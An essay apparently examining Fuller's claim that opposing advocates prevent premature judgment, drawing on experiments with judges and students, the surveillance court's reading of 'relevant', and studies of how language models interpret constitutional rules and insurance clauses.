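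Van Dijk, Sonnemans and Bauw (2012), in *Judicial error by groups and individuals*, tested panels by putting 99 students in Amsterdam into groups of three. Each group received 30 criminal cases, each with three to six pieces of evidence whose exact strength the students knew. Every student first gave a verdict alone, then discussed the case with the other two by online chat and voted again. A correct verdict earned one euro, a wrongful acquittal cost three and a wrongful conviction cost fifteen. Given these payments, students should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeded 80 per cent, so van Dijk and colleagues, unlike the researchers in 1972, knew the right answer in every case. They compared these students with 122 others who had worked entirely alone in an earlier experiment.

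| Average cost of error per case, in euro cents | Students who only ever worked alone | Students who also discussed cases |
|---|---|---|
| One person's verdict | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Majority of three separate verdicts, no discussion | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Majority after discussion | n/a | 21.2 |

Counting three separate votes removed more than a third of the cost. Discussion added little overall, reversing the majority in only 35 of 990 decisions, and roughly two thirds of those reversals were improvements. It helped in the difficult cases, where guilt was between 40 and 80 per cent probable, and slightly hurt in the cases where the evidence of guilt was strongest, probably in both instances because the students kept reminding each other how expensive it was to convict an innocent person. They also seem to have learned from discussion, since their solo verdicts were better than those of the students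 who never conferred, although nobody had told them which verdicts were right.

These are the clearest figures for any of the alternatives, but they concern a different fault from the one Fuller described. The students estimated the probability of guilt quite accurately, and their main error was convicting when that probability was too low. They had no familiar label to judge by, and they received the evidence as coded items already sorted by strength.

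With a familiar label, a panel could do harm. Three experienced judges have seen much the same run of cases and are likely to reach for the same label. Suppose an unusual case misleads each of them 60 per cent of the time. Even if they decide separately, the chance that the majority gets it wrong is

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

or about 65 per cent, which is worse than one judge alone. Majority voting corrects mistakes that most judges avoid and compounds the ones that most judges make. Fuller described a natural human tendency, so in the cases that worried him a second and third judge may only add votes for the wrong answer.

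### Written reasons

American judges say an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify a conclusion that seemed sound and find they can't. The judge then changes her mind. A duty to answer the losing side should make this happen more often, because she can't ignore the facts that trouble her.

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) tested judges in China with a stimulus designed to bias them about a defendant. Judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than judges who decided immediately. A compulsory pause for deliberation worked about as well, so the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from writing. The bias got stronger when somebody else wrote the reasons, much as a law clerk drafts an opinion for an American judge.

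It matters a great deal whether a check comes before or after the judge decides, because a judge who has already decided can use her legal skill to defend the decision. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found Chinese judges doing this in several ways. In an experiment reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), real judges decided an appeal in which the researchers had varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The rates at which judges affirmed differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned what kind of man the defendant was, so an appeal court reading them would have found nothing wrong.

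Having to give reasons may also push judges towards the standard answer. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, ran four experiments that included hard cases, in which the legal rule conflicts with fairness. By Katz's account, judges who had to justify their decisions in writing kept closer to the formal rule. Many people would welcome that. But if a judge tends to treat unusual cases as familiar ones, having to give reasons could make the problem worse by drawing her towards the familiar rule.

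None of these researchers required judges to answer the losing side in particular. Engel cites work in which people who disliked a ruling accepted it more readily when it conceded that their side had a point. That is a good reason to write such rulings, but greater acceptance doesn't make them more accurate. A duty to answer the losing side also assumes that someone has argued its case. If no one has, the judge must invent the argument herself, which amounts to considering the opposite on her own.

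### Arguing one side for forty minutes

Fuller and Randall doubted that one person could build the best case for each side and then judge between them. The closest thing to a test of this is a classroom exercise that Harvard law professor Holger Spamann ran from 2016 to 2019 and reported in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020).

391 law students, in groups of three, staged a Supreme Court argument in *United States v. Newman*, an insider-trading case. One student spoke for the government, one spoke for Newman, and one played a justice. Roles were assigned randomly or alphabetically. In most semesters, the students got their roles in class, read a short summary for 15 to 30 minutes, and argued for ten minutes. They then predicted who would win.

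Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 per cent of those who had argued for Newman and 40 per cent of those who had played justices. The Supreme Court never took the case, so nobody could say which prediction was right, but identical materials can't justify such different answers. Students who had known their role for five days were no more biased than those who had known it for half an hour.

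Before predicting, half the students in the last two semesters read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it. The estimate is imprecise enough that the reminder could have helped a fair amount, but nothing suggests that it eliminated anyone's bias. Money doesn't seem to help either. Stark and Milyavsky mention an experiment in which offering 100 euros for an accurate prediction failed to reduce the same kind of bias.

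This supports Fuller and Randall up to a point. If speaking for one side for a few minutes shifts a person's honest opinion, a judge who argues the driver's defence wholeheartedly will probably not return to neutral just by deciding to. It also answers some of the worry about hired advocates. They start out insincere, but many soon half believe what they say, and an advocate who believes in his case will probably work harder for it.

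However, nobody in the exercise argued both sides. A judge who argued for the driver and then for the prosecution might find that the two biases cancelled out, or that she favored the side she argued last. Adding a fourth student to each group, to argue for the government and then for Newman before predicting, would have shown which happens. Until somebody tries this, the claim that one person cannot replace opposing advocates remains a reasonable guess.

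The same result shows that advocates also make up their minds early, and in this exercise hearing the other side did not undo commitments less than an hour old. Every student who spoke for the government had just listened to an opponent make Newman's case, yet the two sides still ended up 30 points apart. Perhaps the students were too busy preparing replies to listen properly. A judge who has privately made up her mind may listen in much the same way.

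Clients lose money when their lawyers misjudge a case. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of civil trials in California in which 61 per cent of plaintiffs and 24 per cent of defendants had turned down a settlement offer better than the result they got at trial. Cases that settled sensibly never reached trial, so these rates overstate how often lawyers misjudge. The court may also be worse off if lawyers who are sure of their cases stop investigating early.

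### Two cases, two people or a real disagreement

Opposing advocates present a judge with a case for each side, the cases come from people other than herself, and those people disagree, or at least act as if they do. The argument that only opposing advocates will work depends on which of these features keeps her from judging too quickly.

Hearing both sides matters, but it can't fully explain why opposing advocates reduce bias. Spamann's justices heard both sides without arguing for either, and they formed views between the two. But in the 1972 experiment, every student heard both sets of facts, and adding a second presenter still weakened the bias.

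The behaviour of Spamann's advocates suggests that people are drawn towards a case they build, so a judge might stay freer if a second person builds it. This part of Fuller and Randall's claim holds up best, although it rests on an inference from one experiment to another. The benefit doesn't require that second person to represent a party.

An appeal to sincerity doesn't justify the claim that only opposing advocates will work, either. If sincerity turns out to be essential, a colleague who really disagrees is a better remedy than a hired lawyer.

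Fuller and Randall therefore claimed too much. Each alternative has some supporting evidence, and the evidence that the panel improves accuracy is stronger than the evidence for advocates, though it concerns a different kind of mistake. But nobody has compared the alternatives with advocates in the same experiment, using judges who had already settled on a familiar answer. Most participants in the studies of both advocates and the alternatives were also students, which may matter more than it seems. When Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave one case to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students, the students followed the law rather than their sympathies, and the judges did the opposite. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that we are likely to learn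 much about courts only from fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges. By that standard, the 1972 experiment is as weak as most studies of the alternatives.

A court that wanted to act on this evidence without hiring lawyers could ask one of its three judges to build the case for whichever side seemed to be losing. That judge should probably not vote afterwards, because building the case may persuade her of it within forty minutes.

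## Whether the argument holds for reading a legal text

Fuller's judge hears evidence over days or weeks and goes wrong by deciding before it has all come in. A statute or a charter is complete from the start, and a judge who misreads it can read it again. Advocates also have less power to distort it. The student lawyers in Sheppard and Vidmar's experiments shifted their witnesses' testimony, but a lawyer who misquotes a charter can't change the copy in front of the judge.

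Damaska gives some support to the case for confining Fuller's argument to questions of fact. He notes that courts occasionally take evidence about the law, but only to establish that a rule exists, not that it leads to a particular answer.

Rereading, however, helps only a judge who suspects she has missed something. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be annoying" may be about relatives who come to stay or about going to see them, and someone who has taken it one way could read it ten times without noticing the other. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) uses the sentence to illustrate an ambiguity that people recognise as soon as somebody points it out. It also describes an English case in which a buyer had agreed to take cotton from a ship called the *Peerless*, sailing from Bombay. Two ships of that name sailed, one in October 1863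 and one in December. The price fell in between, the buyer refused the cotton on the second ship, and the court found that there was no contract because the parties had different shipments in mind. Anyone who heard both parties would know that there were two ships.

Other disputes about words continue after everyone has understood the case. Two linguists gave 67 people a story in which a man phones his boss and claims to be sick so that he can go to a championship game, and then turns out to have food poisoning. According to Solan and colleagues, 57 per cent thought he had lied, 31 per cent thought he had not, and the rest could not decide, although all of them knew all the facts. People agree about typical lies, but when a case has only some of the usual features, they disagree about whether the word applies.

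An opposing advocate can do more about the first kind of dispute than the second. If the judge has overlooked the other *Peerless*, the advocate can correct her in one sentence. If she thinks the man with food poisoning told the truth, the advocate can explain why he might still be a liar, but she may understand the explanation and keep her opinion.

For a text, then, settling "too early" must mean settling on a reading before considering what else the words could mean and what else bears on them. All of that material may have been available from the start.

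### A vote behind locked doors

Suppose a town's charter, adopted in 1921, contains the words "the assembly shall meet in public". One evening the assembly locks its chamber doors, broadcasts the whole meeting live on the town's website, and votes to close a school. A parent asks a court to annul the vote.

In a judge-led court, the judge starts with a file containing the parent's complaint, the minutes and a recording. She has watched many public bodies online, and to her "in public" means that anyone who wants to can see what happens. On this familiar reading, she needs to know whether the town announced the broadcast and whether it ran without interruption. She questions the town's technician, gets satisfactory answers, and is ready to find that the meeting was lawful.

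She was not careless, but she went from the rule to the facts only once, whereas Damaska described judges going back and forth between them. She chose her questions based on her reading, and the answers fitted it. She never asked whether anyone had come to the door. Suppose that forty parents were standing outside in the rain, and that two members of the assembly had said they would rather not vote in front of them. Had she heard this, she might have wondered whether "in public" means in the presence of the public. She had the charter all along but lacked the facts that would have made her doubt her reading of it.

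In an adversary court, the parent's lawyer has a reason to find the forty parents, because her client loses on the familiar reading. She argues that the charter requires open doors, and looks for support outside the six disputed words. One clause lets the assembly remove anyone who disturbs its proceedings, which suggests that the drafters expected outsiders to be in the room. Another already requires the assembly to publish a full record, so "in public" should require more than keeping people informed. She has also found that the council the assembly replaced admitted one newspaper reporter and nobody else, so the drafters had lived under a body whose meetings they could read about but not attend. She says the rule is meant to make people who close a school do so in front of the families affected, and that a camera shows only what its operator points it at.

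The town's lawyer answers that the purpose was to hold the assembly to account, and that 3,000 people watched the broadcast while the gallery seats sixty. Live video didn't exist in 1921, so nobody could have rejected it then. The clause about disturbances applies if outsiders are present and doesn't entitle them to be there.

After this the judge may still decide for the town, and she may be right. She now knows that she is choosing between two readings, and she has some grounds for her choice. But the advocates have not shown her which reading is correct, because the charter's drafters left no answer that anyone can check.

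She would probably have heard almost as much about the words in the judge-led court, because continental lawyers also argue about the law once the evidence is complete. The parent's lawyer could raise the open-door reading then, and the judge could reread the charter. It would be harder to go back to the witnesses if the hearing had finished without any mention of the people outside. For a text, the difference between the two legal traditions therefore matters less than whether the court hears a rival reading, and whether it hears it early enough to look for the relevant facts.

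The lawyers helped partly by knowing where to look. Garner, the editor of *Black's Law Dictionary*, argues that different kinds of ambiguity call for different material, with usage and dictionaries for the sense of a word, parallel provisions for grammar, and the surrounding circumstances for what the words refer to. A dictionary would have been little use to the judge in the example, since a good one would list both senses of "in public".

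More material can also do harm. Many American judges hold that they should consult a law's legislative history, or the position of the agency that administers it, only if the text is unclear. In *If the Text is Clear*, Samaha (2018) tested whether judges could keep to that order. He found little evidence that legislative history improperly influenced them in a case about a trade name, but he found that an agency's position did improperly influence them in an election case. An advocate who tells the judge about the old council and its one reporter may be giving her information she should have ignored under her own rules.

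### How many other readers agree

A judge who calls the charter's words plain is usually assuming that other people would read them as she does. Researchers can test that assumption with a survey, although they can't check the reading itself against a film of what really happened.

This assumption has legal consequences. American courts generally refuse to hear outside evidence that would contradict a clearly worded contract. They read unclear insurance policies in favour of the policyholder, and unclear criminal statutes in favour of the defendant. A judge who doesn't notice that the wording is unclear won't apply these last two rules.

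Solan and colleagues gave a short insurance dispute to each of 120 people queuing at a refreshment stand in a park. In one dispute, workers who tested sandblasting equipment inhaled contaminated sand and fell ill, and participants had to say whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the other, dynamite at a building site shook a house a quarter of a mile away, and participants had to say whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. They then estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. For half of the participants, "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer did not. This made no significant difference, so sympathy for one side is unlikely to explain the answers.

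The researchers later gave the same disputes to 64 state and federal judges at a conference. The judges estimated how many other judges would agree with them. The table leaves out the people who could not decide.

| Group and dispute | Answer | Share who gave it | Their average estimate of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, pollution | Yes | 45% | 61% |
| Public, pollution | No | 42% | 63% |
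| Public, earth movement | Yes | 40% | 67% |
| Public, earth movement | No | 40% | 63% |
| Judges, pollution | Yes | 12% | 70% |
| Judges, pollution | No | 61% | 69% |
| Judges, earth movement | Yes | 23% | 71% |
| Judges, earth movement | No | 71% | 73% |

Across all answers, members of the public overestimated agreement by 19 percentage points in the pollution dispute and 24 in the other. The judges overestimated it by 26 and 15 points. The four judges who thought the sand was pollution expected about 70 per cent of their colleagues to say the same. Even the nine who could not decide expected 77 per cent of judges to be undecided also.

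Psychologists call this false consensus bias. Part of it may be quite sensible, though. Imagine someone who has no idea how opinion divides between two answers and treats every division as equally likely. Her own answer is a sample of one, and it should make her think that her side is the larger. If *p* is the share of people who agree with her, her best estimate of it is

∫p² dp ÷ ∫p dp = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

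where both integrals run from 0 to 1. She should guess 67 per cent. Over a wide range of questions such guesses would be about right, but Solan and colleagues picked disputes over which courts had already disagreed, and where opinion is evenly split everybody who guesses 67 per cent guesses too high.

The judges' estimates look much like this. They estimated agreement at about 70 per cent whether they were in a large majority or a tiny minority. Apparently they could infer very little from their own reading of the words about how anyone else would read them.

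A larger survey had a similar result. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,380 people online and tested 25 terms from consumer insurance. In one disputed case, a policy covers damage "from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and a gale drives waves from a lake into a house. People overestimated agreement on disputed cases by 15 points on average. When nearly everyone agreed, people sometimes underestimated agreement slightly, as they would if they always guessed around two-thirds. The researchers also misjudged some cases. They wrote one set of claims that they thought the policy plainly did not cover, but only 72 per cent of answers to those claims were "no".

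These findings support half of what Fuller's argument needs to apply to texts. Readers do settle on one meaning without realising how many other readers have settled on a different one. It is less clear whether they choose that meaning because it is familiar, since the surveys did not vary how often readers had met a term before.

No one tested whether an opposing argument would help, either. Solan and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which telling people about the bias made no significant difference to it, so a general warning is probably not enough. They recommend that judges pay attention to actual disagreement among other courts. American courts differ on this. An Ohio court once held that conflicting decisions established that a clause was ambiguous, but a federal appeals court applying Ohio law in 1992 insisted on judging the words for itself. *Does judicial disagreement imply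 ambiguity?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that other judges' votes are informative only if those judges share the relevant parts of one's approach to interpretation. For example, a judge who goes strictly by the words learns little about their meaning from a colleague who was asking what the legislature wanted.

An advocate's disagreement is weaker evidence of ambiguity than a judge's. Courts repeatedly say that a contract is not ambiguous just because the parties read it differently. Otherwise, any party could make a clause ambiguous by hiring someone to dispute it. The parent's lawyer in the charter case would have found an open-door reading whether half of citizens held it or only one in a hundred did. Her argument can make the judge see a second meaning, but it doesn't show that anyone else would have thought of it.

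### Readers who find the meaning they prefer

Fuller worried that a judge would settle too quickly on the familiar answer. A reader may also settle on the answer she wants, and this may be the greater danger when the dispute is over a statute.

Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, point out that a person who calls a text ambiguous may mean either that she is unsure what it means or that readers would disagree about it, however sure each of them feels. They surveyed nearly 1,000 law students. When they asked directly whether a statute was ambiguous, the answers depended strongly on which outcome the student preferred, and students with strong preferences were much less likely to call it ambiguous. This bias did not appear when they asked whether ordinary readers would agree about the meaning.

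One case concerned a five-year minimum sentence for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. The defendant had 50 milligrams of the drug on blotter paper. With the paper, it weighed five grams. Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010) quotes Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, who was surprised that so many first-year students found the statute clear. Every judge on his court and every Supreme Court justice had thought it ambiguous, and they disagreed only about what to do next. Unlike the students, the judges also knew that the same statute set separate penalties for pure and diluted PCP but counted the whole mixture for every other drug, which implied that the paper should count.

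The judges may have seen the ambiguity partly because lawyers had argued both sides in front of them, but they also had years of training and the rest of the statute. William Eskridge, an expert on statutes, raised a different doubt in the same debate. Survey respondents repeatedly had to say which reading was "better", and a new student might well take that as a question about what the law should be.

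Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, went on to ask over 1,500 law students what statutes mean. The students knew which reading each side proposed. They stated which side they wanted to win as a matter of policy, but were told to set that preference aside when interpreting the text. In one case, the defendant had sold a pornographic video of a girl under 18 and said he had not known her age. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped such material, and the dispute was whether he had to know that she was a minor to be guilty.

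Of the students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85 per cent thought its reading fitted the ordinary meaning better, compared with 11 per cent of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. Other students had to say which reading ordinary readers of English would think better. Their figures were 37 and 40 per cent, so the gap nearly disappeared. Asking what the drafters had intended narrowed it much less, perhaps because people imagine that legislators think as they do.

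The question about ordinary readers worked less well in some of the other cases, where preferences still had a visible influence. The researchers also didn't assign the preferences, so some students may have come to want the outcome that their reading of the statute produced. But that alone doesn't easily explain why the gap disappeared when the question changed.

These students had both readings in front of them, as they would after hearing two advocates, and most of those with strong preferences still chose the reading they liked. Stating the opposing reading was not enough. But nobody argued for it, and an advocate who explained the grammar or pointed to another section might have moved some of them. Changing the question did move them, and that takes no extra effort and no opponent, which is one more reason to doubt that adversary presentation is the only remedy.

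The law students' result appears to conflict with the sandblasting survey, in which people also had to think about other readers and still exaggerated how many agreed with them. The order of the questions may explain the difference. Solan and colleagues asked people to give their own interpretation first and then predict how many others would agree, whereas the law students considered how an ordinary reader would interpret the text without giving an interpretation of their own. If this is right, a judge should ask herself how others would read a clause before she decides what she thinks it means, though nobody has yet tested this on judges.

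### "Relevant" in the surveillance court

For seven years, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled on the meaning of a single word while hearing only the government's side. The court is a panel of federal judges who consider government requests for surveillance, usually in secret. In May 2006 it first ordered telephone companies to give the National Security Agency their call records in bulk. The records covered the calls of millions of people and showed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

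The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain records if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Almost none of the people in the records had any connection with terrorism. The government argued that investigators could find unknown contacts of known suspects only by searching a complete collection, so the whole collection was relevant.

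No one argued the other side before the judges. The companies had a right to challenge the orders, but none had done so by the summer of 2013. In a January 2014 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, pointed out that until August 2013 the court had written no opinion explaining why section 215 allowed the programme. By that August, Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had already made the programme public.

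The court may have judged too quickly by the familiar, as Fuller warned. Its reading of "relevant" was strange for such an ordinary word, but in 2004 it had accepted a similar reading in a different statute, for records of internet communications, and the government cited that decision in 2006. It is equally possible that the judges trusted the only lawyers who appeared before them, or that they thought the argument correct. The order gives no written reasons, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

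The American Civil Liberties Union, a customer of one of the companies, sued in June 2013. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, an ordinary court heard arguments for both readings. In December 2013 Judge William Pauley, in New York, ruled for the government. He held that the statute did not allow the ACLU to bring this claim and that the claim would fail anyway, because the government could not connect the relevant pieces of information unless it had all of them.

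A month later, three of the five members of the Oversight Board concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme. They objected that the records had no link to any particular investigation when the agency collected them, and that calling them all "relevant" redefined the word. As a good advocate would, they also read the rest of the section and pointed out that it allowed the FBI to obtain records, while a different agency was receiving these. The other two members disagreed with the majority about the law.

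On 7 May 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed Pauley's decision and held that the programme went beyond the statute. The government had compared its orders to grand jury subpoenas, which can sweep in many irrelevant papers. The court replied that a grand jury investigates something in particular, and its demands are usually limited by subject or time. The court also noted that Section 215 excluded "threat assessments", the FBI's preliminary inquiries. It made little sense, in the court's view, for Congress to forbid collecting records at that stage while allowing the collection of everyone's records before any inquiry had begun. The government also argued that Congress had approved its reading by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011. The judges didn't accept that Congress could have endorsed an interpretation that was kept secret from the public and that many members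 of Congress may not have known about.

The contrast between the courts does not clearly support Fuller. The court that heard one side accepted the reading and the Second Circuit, which heard both, rejected it, but Pauley also heard both sides and accepted it, and the Board was divided. Many other things had also changed between 2006 and 2015. The programme was no longer secret, the country had argued about it for two years, and different judges were deciding. The surveillance court also kept to its view after reading an opposing brief. In June 2015 Judge Michael Mosman considered a brief against the programme from the campaign group FreedomWorks and a former attorney general of Virginia. He let the collection continue for a six-month transition that Congress had just arranged, and wrote that he disagreed with the Second Circuit.

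The litigation does show that the opposing reading was serious. Three appeal judges and three members of the Board adopted it after studying it, and in 2006 no lawyer had the job of arguing it to the judge.

### Outside advocates since 2015

Congress changed this in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, which also ended the bulk collection of telephone records. The presiding judges of the surveillance court and its appeal court now had to designate at least five outsiders who could serve as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. If a request involved a new or significant interpretation of the law, the court had to appoint one of them unless it found that inappropriate.

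These advocates are closer to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate than to Fuller's lawyers, because they have no client and cannot appeal on anyone's behalf. One of the first, the former prosecutor Amy Jeffress, argued in 2015 against the rules under which the FBI searched intercepted messages for information about Americans in ordinary criminal cases. Judge Thomas Hogan rejected her argument and approved the rules. But he ordered the government to report to the court when agents read information found in such searches, so the court still learned more about the facts.

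The weak point in the 2015 law is that the judge decides when to call an advocate. She has to appoint one only if she recognises that an interpretation is new or significant, and a judge who sees only one possible meaning has little reason to think she is interpreting anything. The judges in the sandblasting survey who were most mistaken about their colleagues would have felt no need for help. In April 2024 Congress partly removed this difficulty for the court's yearly review of the programme that intercepts foreigners' communications. In that review, the court must appoint an advocate even if the judge has not noticed a difficult question of interpretation, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay.

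## How language models read rules and legal texts by default

A judge who sees only one meaning in a text has no reason to ask an advocate to argue for another, and a chatbot that gives her only that meaning won't make her doubt it. Corbo (2026) recounts in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* that when Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it described only a sled. Merriam-Webster also lists a sharp decline and, in some regions, a stocking cap, so in a dispute over a lost hat, ChatGPT's answer would have omitted the relevant meaning.

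To establish that models have a default reading in general, researchers need more than one answer about one word. They need to find a model leaning the same way across many rules or cases when nobody tells it how to interpret them.

### Fifty-six rules and five model judges

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a leaning in 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023. The principles were written for choosing between two replies, for instance by which one was less risky for humanity in the long run. The researchers rephrased each principle as a rule that a single reply could follow or break.

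How a model reads such rules matters because Constitutional AI uses a model's judgments to train another model. After a first stage of criticising replies, a model picks which of two replies better follows a randomly chosen principle, and developers train a new model on those picks. If the judging model takes "harm" to mean only physical harm, the new model learns from that reading. As He and colleagues point out, this procedure prescribes no interpretive method and supplies no record of what the drafters intended. Courts often have such a record, although judges disagree about when to use it.

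The researchers drew 5,000 real conversations between people and chatbots from a public collection called WildChat. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule, either without guidance or with a prompt giving one of 12 interpretive strategies adapted from American law. The Narrow strategy resembles textualism, which keeps close to the words, and the Broad strategy resembles purposivism, which reads the words in light of the rule's purpose. The other ten came from more specific maxims lawyers use to read statutes.

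To measure default leaning, He and colleagues had each model judge the same conversations without guidance, with the Broad strategy and with the Narrow strategy. They kept only the conversations in which Broad and Narrow produced opposite verdicts, then scored the unguided verdict +1 if it matched Broad and −1 if it matched Narrow. For example, a model whose unguided verdict matched Broad in 70 of 100 such conversations would average +0.4.

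All five models leaned Broad on average, some more strongly than others, but the leaning depended on the rule. The broad reading dominated entirely on the rules about minimising existential risks for humanity and about supporting life, liberty and personal security. Most models leaned Narrow on a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism, and on another about not offending non-western cultural traditions. A model's average leaning is therefore a poor guide to how it will read a particular clause.

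This is good evidence that these models had default readings, but it doesn't show that the readings were unusual, because He and colleagues compared the models with instructed versions of themselves rather than with people. If most people would also read a rule about existential risk broadly, the models' broad reading was ordinary.

Although the models leaned in the same direction, they often reached different verdicts. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations. One required a reply to clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

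These figures probably overstate how far the models disagreed about equality or human welfare. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets one, and two models judge whether the reply indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. One may find a breach because the reply never mentions humanity, while the other finds compliance because nothing in it is selfish. They disagree about whether silence counts as compliance, which is a real question of interpretation but a much smaller one than what would benefit humanity. He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI doesn't first check whether a rule applies to a conversation.

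### Instructions and redrafting

He and colleagues tried two remedies for the disagreement, which they measured as entropy. If a share *p* of the interpreters finds that a reply complies, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly. Among five models, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

For the first remedy, the researchers left the rules unchanged and told all five models to use the same strategy. They tried this on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. On each, judging without guidance produced the highest entropy or close to it. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. Rules that cause less disagreement would have less to gain. Still, the result suggests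 the drafters of a constitution could make its interpretation more uniform by stating in the text how to read it, though uniformity would not show that they had chosen the right method.

The second remedy was to redraft the rules. This time the researchers used one model as 12 interpreters by prompting it with each of the 12 strategies in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced the entropy. In another version, they trained the smaller model to redraft, rewarding it for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original text. The table shows the best results for the five rules they tried.

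| What the original rule required | What the redrafted rule required | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
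| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

When one of 12 interpreters dissents, the entropy is about 0.41. The rule about overall threats therefore started with as much disagreement as if one interpreter had dissented in every conversation. After redrafting, the disagreement fell to what it would be if one interpreter had dissented in about one conversation out of 12.

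Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. That seems generous for the first three rules, which used to require doing something and now only forbid doing the opposite. It was unclear whether a cake recipe met the old rule about opposing torture, but it clearly meets the new one because it doesn't promote torture. This difference may explain much of the improvement. The new rule also permits a chatbot to give a neutral summary of the evidence when someone asks whether torture works, while the old one told it to argue against torture. (One passage of the study describes this change the other way round, but the listed rules match the table.) He and colleagues accept that more consistent judgments may still depart from what the rule's makers intended.

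### From "flood" to a bathtub full of paint

*Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2023) argued that a model's default reading could help courts, using the lawsuits that followed Hurricane Katrina as an example. Insurance policies excluded damage from a "flood", and householders in New Orleans argued that the word did not cover water that escaped because of engineers' negligence with the levees. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises, and decided that "flood" meant any inundation, whatever its cause.

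Arbel and Hoffman used models that turn text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They measured how far the policy's flood clause was from phrases naming various causes. The distances did not clearly separate natural from human causes, but a flood caused by joy, included as a check, was farther from the clause than one caused by rainfall. They took this as cheap and objective support for the court.

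The distances are weak support because they show which phrases resemble each other, and two phrases can be alike without an insurer having promised to treat them alike. Arbel and Hoffman conceded that judges have no scientific cut-off for deciding when a phrase is close enough, and they combined ten models because they had found the results fragile. They claimed more broadly that the method would be good enough for many cases that courts now decide by more expensive and arguably less certain means.

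Later tests have mostly gone against them. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, had a model paraphrase five of their scenarios 2,000 times each and found that the answers varied considerably with the wording. Purushothama and colleagues ran a larger test with tighter control over the wording. They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes from the online survey by Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, which had collected about 30 answers to each. They asked nine versions of the question, including whether the policyholder was covered, whether the model agreed that he was covered, and whether it agreed that he was not.

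A reader who understood the dispute would give equivalent answers to all nine versions. This happened in nine of 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. Changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of cases in which Llama 70B, one of the larger models, found coverage by 44 percentage points. The shift was 46 points in the version trained to follow instructions. A lawyer who noticed this could try different wordings until one produced the answer her client needed.

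GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, was more consistent. It gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. So it had a default reading in most cases, though an awkwardly worded question could still reverse it.

The researchers then compared the models' probabilities with the share of people who thought each claim was covered. With the plainest wording, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in people's answers across disputes (R² = 0.60). The best figure for Llama 70B was 52 per cent, and no smaller model exceeded 27 per cent. Even with a cut-off chosen in hindsight, GPT-4 predicted the majority's answer in only 83 per cent of disputes, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered".

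In one of the disputes GPT-4 got wrong, an artist fills her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip sculptures in. The tub cracks, and paint ruins her walls. Her insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people did, perhaps because paint is not water. The question had drawn attention to the words "internal source", and the bathtub is plainly an internal source.

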